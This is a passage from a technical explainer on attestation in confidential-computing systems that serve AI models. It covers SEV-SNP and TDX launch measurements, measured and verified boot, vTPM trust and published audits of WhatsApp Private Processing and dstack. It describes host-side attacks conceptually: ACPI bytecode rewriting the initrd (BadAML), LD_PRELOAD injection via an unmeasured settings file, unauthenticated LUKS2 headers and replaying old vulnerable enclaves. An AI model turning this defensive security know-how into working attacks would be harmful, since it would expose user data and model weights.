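# Tampering after launch measurement in confidential AI systems, and whether verified parts make a verified whole

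## What does a launch measurement prove?

Confidential computing is a family of hardware techniques for running software on a machine whose operator should not be able to read or alter it. The software runs in an isolated space called a trusted execution environment (TEE). A confidential virtual machine (CVM) is a TEE that holds a whole virtual machine, including its operating system. Two widely used designs, AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX, have the processor encrypt the virtual machine's memory with keys that the hypervisor, the program that creates and schedules virtual machines, never obtains. SEV-SNP also protects the memory's integrity. According to the white paper that introduced it (AMD, 2020), a virtual machine that can read a private page must read the value it last wrote there.

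Large AI models run mostly on GPUs, so the boundary must include them too. A confidential GPU boots into a protected state, and the hardware encrypts its link to the processor and any links to other GPUs in the machine. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, found that these protections reduce inference throughput by about 1–3% on a well-configured server and by 30–40% with unadjusted software. They assumed the security guarantee holds and measured only the effect on performance.

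A remote client cannot see this hardware. The client receives a signed statement about the CVM, and the core of that statement is the launch measurement, a cryptographic hash (a short fingerprint) of the memory the CVM started with.

### Who needs protection from whom

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) distinguishes three parties. The user owns the text sent to the model and its answers, and wants to keep both from the model's owner and whoever runs the machines. The model owner wants to keep the weights, the model's learned numbers, from the user and whoever runs the machines. The service provider wants to host the service while assuring the other two that it can't see the user's data or the weights. Protecting user data and protecting weights require separate designs, and a service can have one without the other. For example, a provider that decrypts each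 request before passing it on can read the user's text, even if it can't see the weights.

In its general threat model, AMD treats the host's BIOS, the hypervisor, device drivers, attached devices and all other virtual machines as malicious and possibly working together. It trusts the processor chip, the AMD Secure Processor (a small separate processor on that chip that handles keys and measurements) and the confidential virtual machine (CVM) itself. The hardware defends the CVM against its surroundings, but not against what the CVM's own software does.

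A host can always refuse to run the machine, and AMD's threat model excludes this attack. It also excludes tampering with the memory bus while the machine is running, and several side channels, which leak information through timing or patterns of memory access. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists similar exclusions for AI services and adds a malicious guest image from the model provider, vulnerable inference code inside the CVM, and an application that logs its users' data.

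### One launch, step by step

On SEV-SNP, a launch and its verification run as follows.

1. The hypervisor supplies an initial image, mostly boot code. The image starts out unencrypted, so it should hold no secrets.
2. The hypervisor asks the Secure Processor to install the image's pages in the new machine's memory. The Secure Processor hashes the contents of each page, together with its type and the address at which it will sit. Moving a page changes the result as surely as editing it.
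3. When the last page is in, the Secure Processor fixes the result, the launch digest. The machine's owner may attach a signed block naming the expected digest, and the Secure Processor accepts the block only if the two agree.
4. The CVM starts to run.
5. At any later time, software inside the CVM can ask the Secure Processor for an attestation report. The report carries the launch digest in a field named MEASUREMENT, along with version information about the platform and a block of data that the CVM's software chose.
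6. The Secure Processor signs the report with a key derived from a secret in the chip and from the versions of its trusted firmware. Old firmware cannot derive the key that belongs to a newer version.
7. A verifier checks the report and decides whether to trust the system.

TDX produces the same result with different components. The TDX module, Intel software running in a protected processor mode, builds a SHA-384 digest called MRTD (measurement of the trust domain, "trust domain" being Intel's name for a CVM). Intel (2025) specifies that adding a page to the machine adds the page's address to the digest, and that a separate operation adds its contents, 256 bytes at a time. The loader may skip measuring the contents of a page that the CVM's own code will wipe before using it. Once the host finalises the measurement, it can't add more pages to the measurement. For a remote client, another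 trusted component converts the module's local report into a signed "quote".

So even the initial memory does not always go into the hash byte for byte. SEV-SNP has its own exception, a page that describes the processor's features. The Secure Processor checks the values on that page against a policy but does not measure them, according to *The Definitive SEV Guest API Documentation* in the Linux kernel documentation.

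The verifier may be the client's own program or an outside service. Google Cloud's *Remote attestation overview* distinguishes the verifier from the "relying party", which holds something the CVM needs, such as a decryption key, and acts on the verifier's result. Both kinds of verifier make much the same checks. The verifier follows the signing key's certificate back to AMD or Intel and confirms the signature. It checks that the platform's firmware is recent enough and that debug mode is off, since debug mode lets an operator watch the CVM. Then it compares the measurement with its reference values, which are the digests of approved software.

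Somebody has to supply those values. Google publishes signed endorsements for the virtual firmware on its cloud, so a customer can look up a digest and confirm that Google endorsed it. A match establishes that the CVM started with firmware Google released, but it doesn't show the customer what the firmware does.

A digest identifies an exact sequence of bytes, and it is only as informative as the link between those bytes and code that someone has read. Without that link, an approved digest shows only that the publisher approved those bytes. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend builds that anyone can reproduce, so that each party can compile the published source and compare the result with the released image. Where that is impossible, they suggest analysing the compiled program against its source, or relying on a third party who has either reproduced the build or done that analysis.

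### Tying the report to a connection

A real CVM could produce a valid report while the client's connection ends outside it, at a program the host controls. The CVM-supplied block of data in the report prevents this.

Software in the CVM generates a pair of keys, keeps the private key in protected memory, and includes a hash of the public key in its request for a report. The hardware signs that hash together with the launch digest. The client receives the public key and the report, verifies the report, and checks that the key's hash matches the one in the report. If it does, the client encrypts its data to that key or uses the key to set up an encrypted channel. A host in the middle can still relay or drop the traffic, but it lacks the private key. In TDX, the hash goes in a field called REPORTDATA. Secret Network, whose SecretVM product runs on SEV-SNP, documents a variant in which the corresponding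 field holds the fingerprint of the certificate that secures the web connection.

This link, or binding, depends on the private key staying inside the CVM. The hardware signs whatever value the CVM's software provides and does not check where the matching private key is kept. Whether the key stays inside depends on the software that generated it. A badly written program could write its private key to an unencrypted disk and still obtain a valid report.

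### What the measurement covers

A launch measurement's usefulness to the user of an AI service depends on how much of the service is in the initial memory pages it covers, which is usually very little. Intel notes that these pages typically hold the virtual BIOS and some empty working space, and that most of a CVM's code and data arrives later. *Unifying Confidential Attestation* (KVM Forum, 2022) describes the launch digest as a hash of the firmware and the starting state of the virtual processors.

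The table lists the parts of a typical service in the order in which they appear.

| Part of the service | How it arrives | Does the launch measurement normally cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual firmware | In the initial memory pages | Yes |
| Kernel, the core of the operating system | The firmware loads it | Only if the initial pages include its hash |
| Root file system, with the system's programs | The kernel mounts it | Only if a measured part checks its hash |
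| Containers, the packaged applications | The running system fetches and starts them | No, except in designs that fix them in advance |
| GPU driver | The running system loads it | No, unless it is part of a covered file system |
| Model weights | The inference program fetches and decrypts them | No |
| Prompts, meaning the operator's standing instructions to the model | The application supplies them | No |
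| Requests, the user's own text and files | They come over the encrypted connection | No |

In the default arrangement, two customers of the same cloud who use the same firmware and virtual hardware have the same launch digest, even if one runs a medical chatbot and the other runs a program that copies every request to a public website.

Designers can push the boundary outwards. For the older version of SEV, QEMU's *AMD Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV)* gives the digest as

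SHA-256(firmware ‖ kernel hashes ‖ initial processor state),

where ‖ means joining end to end. The kernel is not itself in the measured memory here. Its hash is, and measured firmware can refuse to start a kernel that does not match. Secret Network goes further and describes a measurement that takes in firmware, kernel, kernel command line, root file system and the file that lists the containers. That is a vendor's account of its own product, but the method is sound in principle, because each measured part can hold the hash of the next. The other common route is to record later stages in registers that running software can extend, to which the next section turns.

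In most ordinary deployments, the launch measurement does not cover containers. Galanou, Lubitz and colleagues (2025) explain that the hardware measures what loads at the start, but not the containers and workloads added at runtime. An operator with access to the running system could therefore add a helper container next to the approved one without changing the launch digest. The GPU also needs its own evidence. Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation* has separate procedures for the GPU's driver and for the firmware on the card.

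Leaving model weights out of the launch measurement is nearly unavoidable, because the weights are secret and the host can read the initial image. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore describe the program in the TEE as a loader designed to work with any model. The loader starts, proves its identity to a key server, receives the decryption key and then decrypts the weights. Its launch digest is the same whichever model it loads, so a user who has verified only the digest does not know which model is answering.

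### Three claims that sound like one

Descriptions of attestation tend to slide between three different claims:

- the approved software was loaded;
- the approved software is still what runs;
- the software behaves well.

A description of attestation can shift from what was loaded to what is running within a single sentence. Asad and Grunseid define attestation as a signed measurement of the software loaded at launch, which lets a remote party "verify what is running before trusting it". Pattern Labs and Anthropic write that a TEE can prove it "is running the expected code". Neither wording is unusual, and it does no harm in a paper on GPU speed. But the software that was loaded is the software that is running only if nothing has changed since launch, and a launch measurement contains no information about later changes. It supports only the claim about what was loaded, and only for the parts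 it covers.

The hardware does give a running CVM some protection. On SEV-SNP, the hypervisor cannot simply overwrite the approved program in private memory with another. But this protection comes from the memory controls, not the launch measurement, and it works against outsiders. A CVM can still change from within. It can install an update, start a new container, or accept a login from an administrator. An attacker can also take it over through its network interface. In each case, the CVM writes to its own memory, which the hardware is built to allow.

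A launch measurement proves even less about whether the software behaves well. Suppose an approved release of an inference server has a bug in its request parser that lets an attacker run commands inside the CVM by sending a specially formed request. Pattern Labs and Anthropic name flaws of this kind among the main risks that builders of such systems introduce. The release's digest stays the same after the bug is found and after an attacker exploits it. If the CVM then produces a new report, the signature is valid, the measurement matches its reference value, and the verifier accepts the report. By then the attacker may hold the private key that decrypts the data clients are sending.

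Even after a new release fixes the bug, the old release still verifies wherever its digest remains on a list of reference values. A hostile host can start the old release, pass attestation, obtain the keys to the weights and then exploit the known flaw. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this "bring your own vulnerable enclave" ("enclave" is another word for a TEE). To prevent it, the verifier and the key server must remove the old digest from their lists.

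Some newer proposals keep separate layers of evidence. Invary, a security vendor, describes a framework with three layers, covering the state of the platform, the software image and the state of the running system. The third layer combines the two claims that a launch measurement does not establish, that the kernel is intact and that the system is behaving as expected. It is better to assess these claims separately, because a program can leak data from the moment it starts even if nobody has altered it since it was approved.

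### The gap between check and use

In security engineering, a time-of-check to time-of-use gap is the period between checking something and relying on the result, during which the thing checked can change. One working day at a confidential AI service, with invented clock times, illustrates this gap.

| Point | Time | Event |
|---|---|---|
| T0 | 09:00 | The hardware fixes the launch measurement and the CVM starts |
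| T1 | 09:05 | The CVM loads containers, GPU driver and weights |
| T2 | 14:00 | A client connects, and the CVM obtains a signed report for it |
| T3 | 14:01 | The verifier accepts the report |
| T4 | 14:02 | The client sends its first request |
| T5 | 17:00 | The client sends its last request over the same connection |

The verifier checks the measurement at T3, but the measurement describes memory at T0. The client still relies on it at T5. For the software in the CVM, the gap is therefore eight hours and includes everything that happened at T1.

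Requesting a fresh report does not update the launch measurement. A client can send a nonce, a random number used once, and require it in the signed data. The host then cannot replay an old report, because the hardware must have signed this one at T2. But the report still contains the launch digest from T0, even if the CVM has been running for a year.

Other fields are updated with each report. TDX, for example, reports two versions of its own module, the one present when the CVM was created on that platform and the one present when the CVM requests the report. For the current module version, the gap therefore begins only at T2. Changes can still happen after that. Google Cloud warns that firmware updates to the AMD Secure Processor "can happen at any time", and Intel allows for a TDX module update, or a move of the whole CVM to another machine, without the CVM being directly aware of it.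 If either happens after the local report is made but before it is converted into a signed quote, the conversion can fail, and Intel advises generating a new report and trying again, perhaps three to five times. A change at 15:00 causes no such failure, because the client already has its accepted report and keeps sending requests.

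## How are later boot stages added to the evidence?

A launch measurement usually stops at the virtual firmware. In *Understanding Trust Relationships in Cloud-Based Confidential Computing*, Scopelliti, Baumann and Mühlberg give two reasons why designers don't put everything else into the initial memory, where it would be measured too. First, they cite a study of AMD SEV in which measuring and encrypting even moderately large parts of the initial memory made boot times prohibitively long. Second, reproducible builds get harder with every component added to the image. CVMs therefore boot in stages. The firmware loads the kernel, the kernel unpacks a small temporary file system called the initrd (initial RAM disk), and a script in the initrd mounts the root file system.

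Verified boot and measured boot are two ways to carry trust from one stage to the next. In verified boot, each stage checks the next one against an expected value and stops if it doesn't match. In measured boot, each stage records a hash of the next one and then starts it, whatever the hash is. Lacko and Švenda (2026), in *TPMSpy*, describe the difference as one of timing, because verified boot decides before a component runs, while measured boot collects evidence for a remote party to judge afterwards. Verified boot therefore prevents a malicious kernel from starting, whereas measured boot lets it start and take control with its hash already in the evidence.

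### Verified boot: Meta's chain for WhatsApp

Meta's Private Processing service runs AI features for WhatsApp, such as message summaries, in SEV-SNP CVMs. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025) describes a verified chain that reaches the root file system.

1. The AMD Secure Processor computes a launch digest that covers the firmware, the kernel, the initrd and the kernel command line (the settings passed to the kernel at start).
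2. The boot process verifies the initrd against the hash included in that digest.
3. The initrd contains the SHA-256 hash of the approved root file system. Code in the initrd checks the root file system against it.
4. The root file system contains an attestation agent, which requests hardware reports, and a package loader. These check the containers and other items that arrive later.

Meta's firmware is a reduced version of stage0, from Google's Oak project, modified so that the launch digest covers the kernel, initrd and command line supplied by QEMU. This seems odd at first, because QEMU is part of the host, which may be the attacker.

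Eisoldt, Küchenmeister and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, explain why a similar arrangement is safe for OVMF, a common open-source virtual firmware. QEMU writes the hashes of the kernel, initrd and command line into a table in the firmware before the Secure Processor measures it, and the running firmware checks the components it receives against that table. If a dishonest host writes the hash of its own kernel into the table, the launch digest changes and the verifier rejects it. If the host leaves the table alone and supplies a different kernel, the firmware refuses to boot.

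In Meta's chain, a single launch digest covers the whole root file system, even though none of that file system was in memory at launch. Changing one program changes the file system's hash, which changes the initrd and therefore the digest, so the client has only one value to compare.

Because measurement uses exact hashes, every update produces a new reference value. Meta releases a new base image about once a week, so its clients need a dependable way to learn which digests are current. Secure boot, a common form of verified boot, doesn't need a new reference value for each update because it checks a signature instead of an exact hash. But a signature check accepts every release signed with an approved key, including an old one with a known flaw, unless someone has revoked that release. The client also can't tell from the check which release started.

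A verified chain depends on the code that does the checking. If the comparison in the initrd had a bug, the CVM could start the wrong root file system and still report the approved launch digest.

### Measured boot and the extend rule

Measured boot needs somewhere to keep hashes that later software cannot rewrite. On ordinary PCs and servers this is the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a secure coprocessor with 24 platform configuration registers, or PCRs. Software cannot write to a PCR directly. It can only extend it:

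new value = H(old value ‖ event digest)

H is a cryptographic hash function, and the event digest is the hash of whatever the software is recording. Each new value is computed from the previous one, so the final value depends on every event and on their order.

The system also lists the events in an ordinary file called the event log. The verifier replays the log by starting from the register's initial value and applying the rule to each entry. It then compares the result with the register value in a signed report, which for a TPM is called a quote. The log needs no protection because, if someone tampers with it, the two values won't match.

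A toy version of the rule, simple enough to check by hand, multiplies the old value by 7, adds the event digest and keeps the last three digits. In this example, the register starts at 0 and the CVM records the firmware settings (digest 412), the kernel (87) and the command line (655), in that order. The register goes from 0 to 412 to 971 to 452, and the hardware signs 452. The table shows what happens if someone edits the log before the verifier gets it.

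| Log that the verifier replays | Value after each event | Matches 452? |
|---|---|---|
| Settings, kernel, command line | 412, 971, 452 | Yes |
| Kernel and command line swapped | 412, 539, 860 | No |
| Kernel digest altered from 87 to 88 | 412, 972, 459 | No |
| Kernel entry dropped | 412, 539 | No |

The same check catches a log that names the approved kernel when the CVM loaded a different one. If the CVM loaded the kernel with digest 88, the register holds 459, but the false log replays to 452. With the toy rule, an attacker could remove the mismatch by extending the register with one more event, 239, which brings it back to 452. With a real hash function such as SHA-384, nobody knows a practical way to find such an event.

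Now suppose that a diagnostic program also started during boot and nothing recorded it. The register holds 452, the log has three entries, and replaying the log gives 452, which matches the register. Lacko and Švenda write that replaying a log can show that it is correct, but not that it is complete. A verifier will detect a missing event only if its policy requires that event.

The TPMSpy paper describes a tool of the same name that sits between a virtual machine and a software TPM and captures every command. The researchers used it to study systemd, the program that starts services on most Linux distributions, booting each version from 245 to 258 a thousand times. The captured commands matched the machines' logs, but some of the entries were not in the main log. Linux's Integrity Measurement Architecture, which measures programs as they load, and systemd's own services keep their entries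 in separate files. A verifier that replays only the main log will compute the wrong values for the registers those entries affect and may reject an honest machine. Even TPMSpy cannot detect a component that the virtual machine never measured, since there is no command to capture.

Each stage must therefore measure the next one before running it. If a kernel recorded its own hash after starting, a malicious kernel could record the approved kernel's hash instead. When the firmware takes the measurement, the malicious kernel's true hash is in the register before it runs. The kernel can then add false events, so later entries can't be trusted, but it cannot remove the entry that exposes it. The first program to record anything has no earlier program to measure it, so the launch measurement must cover it.

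### Intel's four runtime registers

TDX has four runtime measurement registers, RTMR0 to RTMR3, which follow the same extend rule. The hardware reports them in the signed quote alongside MRTD, the launch measurement. The table compares the registers' usual contents, as Eisoldt and colleagues list them, with their contents in dstack, a Phala Network system for running containers in TDX CVMs. The dstack column comes from zkSecurity's *Audit of dstack* (2025).

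| Register | Usual contents | Contents in dstack |
|---|---|---|
| MRTD | Virtual firmware and initial configuration | Virtual firmware |
| RTMR0 | Firmware configuration data | Measurements made by the virtual firmware |
| RTMR1 | Operating system code, such as the kernel | Kernel and initrd |
| RTMR2 | Command line and initrd | Command line, including the root file system's hash |
| RTMR3 | Events after boot | The application's identity and configuration |

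The initrd is in a different register in each of the two columns. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) describes a third layout, with the kernel, initrd and boot parameters all in RTMR1 and the operating system's applications in RTMR2. A verifier therefore needs to know each image's register layout as well as its reference values.

Arm's confidential computing design has comparable registers. SEV-SNP has none, according to *Proof of Cloud*, which is one reason verified boot and virtual TPMs matter so much on AMD machines.

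### dstack and its audit

dstack combines both methods. RTMR0 to RTMR2 record which operating system image booted. The root file system's hash is on the measured command line, and the initrd enforces it with dm-verity, a Linux feature that builds a tree of hashes over a disk's blocks so that one root hash fixes them all.

During setup, dstack then records the application by extending RTMR3 with five events: a marker that preparation has begun, the application's ID, the hash of its compose file, the ID of this instance and a closing marker. The compose file specifies the containers to run. The CVM requests its application keys, including the one for its encrypted disk, only after these events, so whoever releases the keys can first check which application they are for. The application can record further events later, but it cannot insert one before the closing marker.

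A client receives a certificate that contains the quote and the event log. The client does the usual checks of the signatures and the key, and also replays the log and compares the results with the quoted registers. A separate tool calculates the expected operating system values on a computer without TDX.

Two zkSecurity consultants audited parts of dstack between 26 May and 13 June 2025. They didn't find a flaw in the extend rule, but several of their findings concern what went into the registers and who looked at the result.

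The most serious problem was in the virtual firmware, which Phala had built in a configuration whose documentation describes the hypervisor as trusted. The measurement of this firmware was accurate, but the firmware wasn't designed to resist the attacker that TDX is supposed to keep out. Phala switched to the configuration designed for an untrusted hypervisor.

Another finding was that the compose file's hash went into RTMR3, but the hashes of the container images did not. If the file specified the "latest" version of an image, anyone with write access to the image registry could replace that image. The CVM would then run the replacement on its next boot, and the compose hash would not change. Phala agreed to state in its documentation that exact image digests are mandatory for production.

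The audit also found a case where the evidence was correct but went unchecked. A compose file can include a script that runs with full privileges before the containers start. The compose hash covers this script, so changing it also changes RTMR3. But the key service in dstack's default test setup never compared the hash with an approved value, so a host could change the script and still receive the application's keys. Phala responded by expanding its documentation. The main practical weakness of measured boot is that recording a change does not prevent harm unless someone checks the record and refuses to proceed.

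Two host-supplied configuration files were missing from RTMR3. zkSecurity rated this as low severity and recommended measuring all of them. Phala considered this unnecessary and added documentation explaining why. The host could also replace a file of encrypted settings, because the key needed to encrypt a new one was public. The measured compose file limited which settings the host could supply, but not their values.

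The production image also included QEMU's guest agent, a program that lets a host run commands inside a virtual machine. The agent needs a device to work, but adding that device at launch would have changed the measurements, and the machine's configuration blocked adding it later. The auditors called that barrier brittle, and Phala removed the agent.

### Who controls the virtual TPM?

Many clouds provide a virtual TPM, or vTPM, which is software that behaves like the chip. Only that software enforces the extend rule, so whoever controls it can reset a register or make it report any value. The TPMSpy paper mentions that an add-on module could alter measurements on their way to the TPM, as a way to test attestation tools. A hostile host that runs the vTPM could also alter measurements, and users of confidential computing can't assume, as those testers can, that the host is friendly.

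AWS runs its vTPM, NitroTPM, outside the CVM under the hypervisor's control. Scopelliti and colleagues say Google's vTPM runs in the hypervisor. Eisoldt and colleagues found no description of how Google's vTPM operates and assumed that it runs outside the CVM. Azure runs its vTPM inside the CVM, in a paravisor, a layer of Microsoft software between the hardware and the customer's operating system.

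Azure also ties the vTPM's key to the hardware report. When the CVM boots, the paravisor requests a report that contains a hash of several items, including the vTPM's public key. A verifier can check AMD's signature on the report, match the hash, and then use the vTPM's key to check the quote. Without this binding, a host could present a genuine hardware report from one CVM with a clean quote from another machine's vTPM.

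Binding does not help much if the host runs the vTPM, because the host then holds the signing key and can sign any register values. On Azure, by contrast, customers could confirm that the key belonged to Microsoft's software in the CVM, but they could not examine that software because the paravisor's source code was closed. Eisoldt and colleagues also could not establish how the vTPM's key is generated.

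Some designs don't need the provider's vTPM. *Towards Trust Proof for Secure Confidential Virtual Machines* (2024) proposes that customers launch a vTPM in its own CVM. On SEV-SNP, a vTPM can also run inside the customer's CVM at a higher privilege level than the operating system, so that a compromised kernel cannot alter it. On TDX, a verifier can compare a vTPM with the hardware's own registers. *Proof of Cloud* notes that this comparison requires several PCRs, because PCR 0, which covers the virtual firmware, is not distinctive enough to identify one machine.

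### What cloud customers could verify

Scopelliti and colleagues tested the SEV-SNP offerings of AWS, Azure and Google Cloud on 26 March 2024, using a scale of attestation levels that starts at 0 for no attestation. Level 1 verifies the hardware, level 2 adds the firmware, level 3 the kernel, initrd and command line, and level 4 the root file system. All three providers reached level 4 if the customer trusted them. The researchers then examined which level a customer could reach without trusting the provider. Attestation without that trust requires a fresh hardware report and provider software that the customer can inspect and rebuild.

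The table combines their results with those of Eisoldt and colleagues, published in March 2025.

| Layer | AWS | Azure | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware report | Customer can request a new one | Only a copy made at boot | Customer can request a new one |
| Virtual firmware | Open source, and the customer can reproduce its measurement | Closed source | Closed source, with reference values from Google |
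| Kernel and root file system | Only through a vTPM in the hypervisor | Only through a vTPM in closed-source software | Only through Google's vTPM |
| Level without trusting the provider, March 2024 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

Azure got a zero because a report made at boot can't include the verifier's nonce, which would rule out a replay.

Level 2 gives very little protection to a customer who distrusts the provider. An attacker can load a malicious operating system on top of the approved firmware and use it to request a genuine report for a key that the attacker holds on an ordinary machine elsewhere. The verifier finds the right hardware and firmware, accepts the key and sends its secrets to the attacker. Scopelliti and colleagues conclude that the guarantees are basically the same as with no attestation.

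The 2025 study found that every offering it examined still required customers to trust the provider. AWS modified customers' disk images with a closed-source tool before launch and did not let customers export the result, so customers couldn't have calculated the right hash even if a trustworthy component had measured the system. When the researchers changed the secure boot settings on AWS, the launch measurement stayed the same. Azure's separate container service put a hash of the customer's container policy into the hardware report, but relied on closed-source Microsoft software to enforce that policy.

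In the same study, Google's TDX machines were the only offering whose measurements identified a particular customer's system. But Google's closed-source firmware makes the first entries in the runtime registers. Google Cloud describes this arrangement as rooting all measurements in hardware. The hardware does store the values, but it doesn't check that a recorded hash belongs to the kernel that starts next, so customers have to trust the firmware to record the right one.

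Researchers disagree on whether customers can reproduce the measurement of Google's SEV-SNP firmware. Eisoldt and her co-authors say customers cannot, because the source is closed, while Sereno, Castro and colleagues say in *Poster* that they can, because Google discloses the compiled binary. Both are right in their own terms, because customers don't need the source to match the released bytes.

Meta avoids most of these problems because it chooses its own firmware, but none of the commercial offerings in the 2025 study let customers choose theirs. Sereno and colleagues point to SNPGuard, an open-source tool that puts the hashes of later boot components into the firmware, much as Meta does, but they list it as an option for customers with their own machines. According to *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (2026), national cybersecurity agencies treat open-source CVM firmware in their recommendations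 as a prerequisite for attestation that customers can verify independently.

Some of these results have already changed. Scopelliti and his co-authors found no published reference values for Google's firmware in March 2024, but Google soon released a tool for checking it, which they thought might raise its score to level 2. As of September 2026, Google Cloud still describes its vTPM as software that Google manages, and the SEV-SNP hardware report as covering only the hardware and firmware environment. A SEV-SNP customer who relies on that vTPM for evidence about the kernel is therefore still trusting Google. On TDX, customers can add their own measurements to RTMR3.

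The AWS and Azure findings are current as of March 2024 and March 2025. In March 2025, Microsoft was developing OpenHCL, an open-source version of its paravisor, but had not yet put it into its CVM service. To know whether the zero still applies, an Azure customer would need to check whether the CVM now runs a paravisor that outsiders can rebuild, and whether software inside the CVM can request a new hardware report.

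## How can unmeasured input change a measured system?

A CVM relies on its host for information such as how many processors it has, which devices it can use and where its disks are. Most of this is unmeasured input, which is data that affects the CVM but isn't covered by any measurement the client checks. A user's request is also unmeasured input, but it is usually harmless because the software processes it as text. Unmeasured input becomes dangerous when approved software lets it determine which code runs, which memory that code can reach, or which key protects a disk.

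If C is the measured code and I is the input from the host, the launch measurement is H(C), and the CVM's behaviour is some function f(C, I). The host can't change C without changing H(C), but it can choose I freely. The attestation report contains the same measurement and a valid signature whatever input the host chooses.

### The audit of WhatsApp's Private Processing

Before Meta launched Private Processing, it hired the security firm Trail of Bits to review the system. *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) reports on the review, which six consultants carried out between 3 and 28 February 2025. The consultants assumed that the attacker might be a Meta employee with physical access to the servers. They had the source code and also started the CVMs under modified hypervisors and with modified disk images. They found 28 issues, and the table shows their status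 after Meta's repairs, which the firm checked between April and August 2025.

| Status | High severity | Medium | Low | Informational | All issues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resolved | 6 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 16 |
| Partly resolved | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Left open | 0 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| Total | 8 | 4 | 4 | 12 | 28 |

Trail of Bits' own summary, *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference*, gives the same totals for the system before launch. It also says that Meta patched all the vulnerabilities that compromised WhatsApp's privacy model. That claim is slightly stronger than the table supports, because Meta had only partly resolved two high-severity issues, one about reproducible builds and one about proving that a processor belongs to Meta. Meta gave reasons for each of the eight issues it left open.

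Meta resolved two high-severity issues that came from unmeasured input, TOB-WAPI-13 and TOB-WAPI-17. The other four high-severity issues it resolved concerned replayed reports, firmware patch levels, GPU attestation and the transparency log.

### A settings file that could load code

In TOB-WAPI-13, the host gave each CVM a virtual disk image with configuration files, certificates and transparency proofs, and the CVM copied a predefined set of these files into its own file system. One of them set environment variables for a service that started before the main server. Environment variables are named settings that a program reads when it starts. Most are harmless, but on Linux the LD_PRELOAD variable makes a program load an extra code library before its own.

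Nothing measured or validated the disk. Someone who controlled the host could therefore add that variable to the file and put a malicious library on the same disk, and the CVM would run the library with full administrator rights. In the auditors' scenario, a Meta engineer uses this to replace the main service with a copy that leaks users' requests through the logs. The client's checks still succeed because the firmware, kernel and root file system are the approved ones.

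The two accounts of the repair differ a little. Hess and colleagues write that the CVM now accepts only a fixed set of variables, with values of at most 50 characters containing only letters, digits, dots, underscores and dashes. Slashes aren't allowed, so a value can't point to a file in another directory. The summary by Trail of Bits mentions the character rule and an explicit check for dangerous variables such as LD_PRELOAD. A list of permitted names also blocks variables that the author of a list of forbidden names wouldn't know to include. The audit report is probably the better guide, since it refers to the specific code changes.

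A smaller finding, TOB-WAPI-14, concerned the script that copied the files. The copying tool treated a line break inside a file name as the boundary between two names, so a crafted name could place a file somewhere the list did not permit. The auditors rated the finding informational because, in that configuration, the file could only land in the top-level directory, where it did no immediate harm. With a slightly different list, the same mistake could have let the host replace a system program. Meta changed the separator and removed the name patterns from the list.

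### Hardware descriptions that contain programs

TOB-WAPI-17 involved a much older and more widespread kind of input. Most operating systems get a description of the machine they run on from tables that follow a standard called ACPI (Advanced Configuration and Power Interface). Some of these tables hold plain data, while others hold small programs in a bytecode called AML (ACPI Machine Language), which the kernel runs when it sets up a device or responds to certain hardware events. AML programs can read and write physical memory, because configuring hardware can require it.

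In a virtual machine, the hypervisor supplies the ACPI tables. This was not a concern when customers had to trust the hypervisor anyway, but in a CVM it means the kernel accepts programs from the party the hardware is supposed to keep out. Memory encryption doesn't help, because the AML interpreter is part of the CVM's own kernel, and the processor decrypts private memory for it as it does for the rest of the CVM.

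Consider a CVM whose measured firmware checks the kernel and initrd against hashes, as in the designs described earlier. It boots in this order:

1. The hardware fixes the launch measurement.
2. The firmware checks the kernel and the initrd.
3. The firmware takes the ACPI tables from the host and passes them to the kernel.
4. The kernel sets up devices and runs the bytecode in the tables.
5. The kernel starts the first program in the initrd.
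6. Software in the CVM requests an attestation report.

A malicious table exploits a time-of-check to time-of-use gap within a single boot. It acts at step 4, after the initrd has passed its check but before the initrd's first program starts, so the table's bytecode can rewrite that program in memory. The report at step 6 still contains the measurement from step 1.

The auditors tested this on Meta's system. They supplied a table describing a fake device, whose set-up routine wrote a marker value to a memory address they had chosen. They then found the marker inside the CVM, which confirmed the write. They did not build an attack that stole messages.

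They drew on *BadAML* (Takekoshi, Mori and colleagues, 2025), in which a research group in Japan showed that a malicious cloud provider could use AML to run arbitrary code in a CVM without affecting attestation. The group demonstrated the attack on Linux and Windows, and the paper won a distinguished paper award at CCS, a major computer security conference. Earlier attacks on CVMs had depended on a particular processor or operating system. Takekoshi and colleagues cite one on the older SEV-ES design and another that injected interrupts into Linux. BadAML instead relies on an interface that operating systems and hypervisors widely support.

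Meyer (2026) describes the demonstration's limits in *Reproducing and mitigating BadAML*. The researchers targeted commercial cloud services, where they didn't control the host, so they loaded the malicious table from inside the CVM. They also left the initrd uncompressed and relied on memory addresses observed in their own set-up.

Meyer works on Contrast, an Edgeless Systems product that runs containers in CVMs. Edgeless controls its own servers, so it could test the whole route from the host into the CVM. The bytecode arrived from the host and overwrote part of a file in private memory. Edgeless had made the target easier to hit by planting a large, marked file in the initrd and turning off compression. Meyer found that the initrd's address changed with the memory size and even after small changes to the image, and his team found no way to predict it without booting the CVM. The route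 into private memory is well established, but a reliable attack on an unmodified production image would take more work.

### A disk header supplied by the host

A host can also influence a disk that the CVM encrypts. In LUKS2, a common disk encryption format on Linux, a volume key encrypts the contents. A header on the disk names the algorithms and stores the volume key, encrypted under a passphrase or similar secret. The CVM can keep the passphrase in protected memory, but the host controls the disk and therefore the header.

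GitLab's *Contrast has insecure LUKS2 persistent storage partitions may be opened and used* (2025) describes a flaw in Contrast's persistent storage. The LUKS2 header is not authenticated, so the CVM can't tell who wrote it. The format also allows a "null" algorithm, meaning no encryption, for the stored volume key. Together, these let a malicious host prepare a volume that opened without an error whatever passphrase the CVM used. The CVM would then write its secret data to a disk the host could read.

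The passphrase stays secret, and the measured code works as its developers wrote it, but they mistakenly treated a successful opening as a sign that the volume was genuine. The damage is limited to what the CVM writes to the false volume. The host still can't decrypt a genuine volume that the CVM filled earlier.

### Input that arrives after boot

So far, the hostile data has mostly arrived while the CVM was starting. Some input has to arrive later. Meta, in the version of its Private Processing white paper dated October 2026, describes two channels through which the hypervisor passes files to the CVM:

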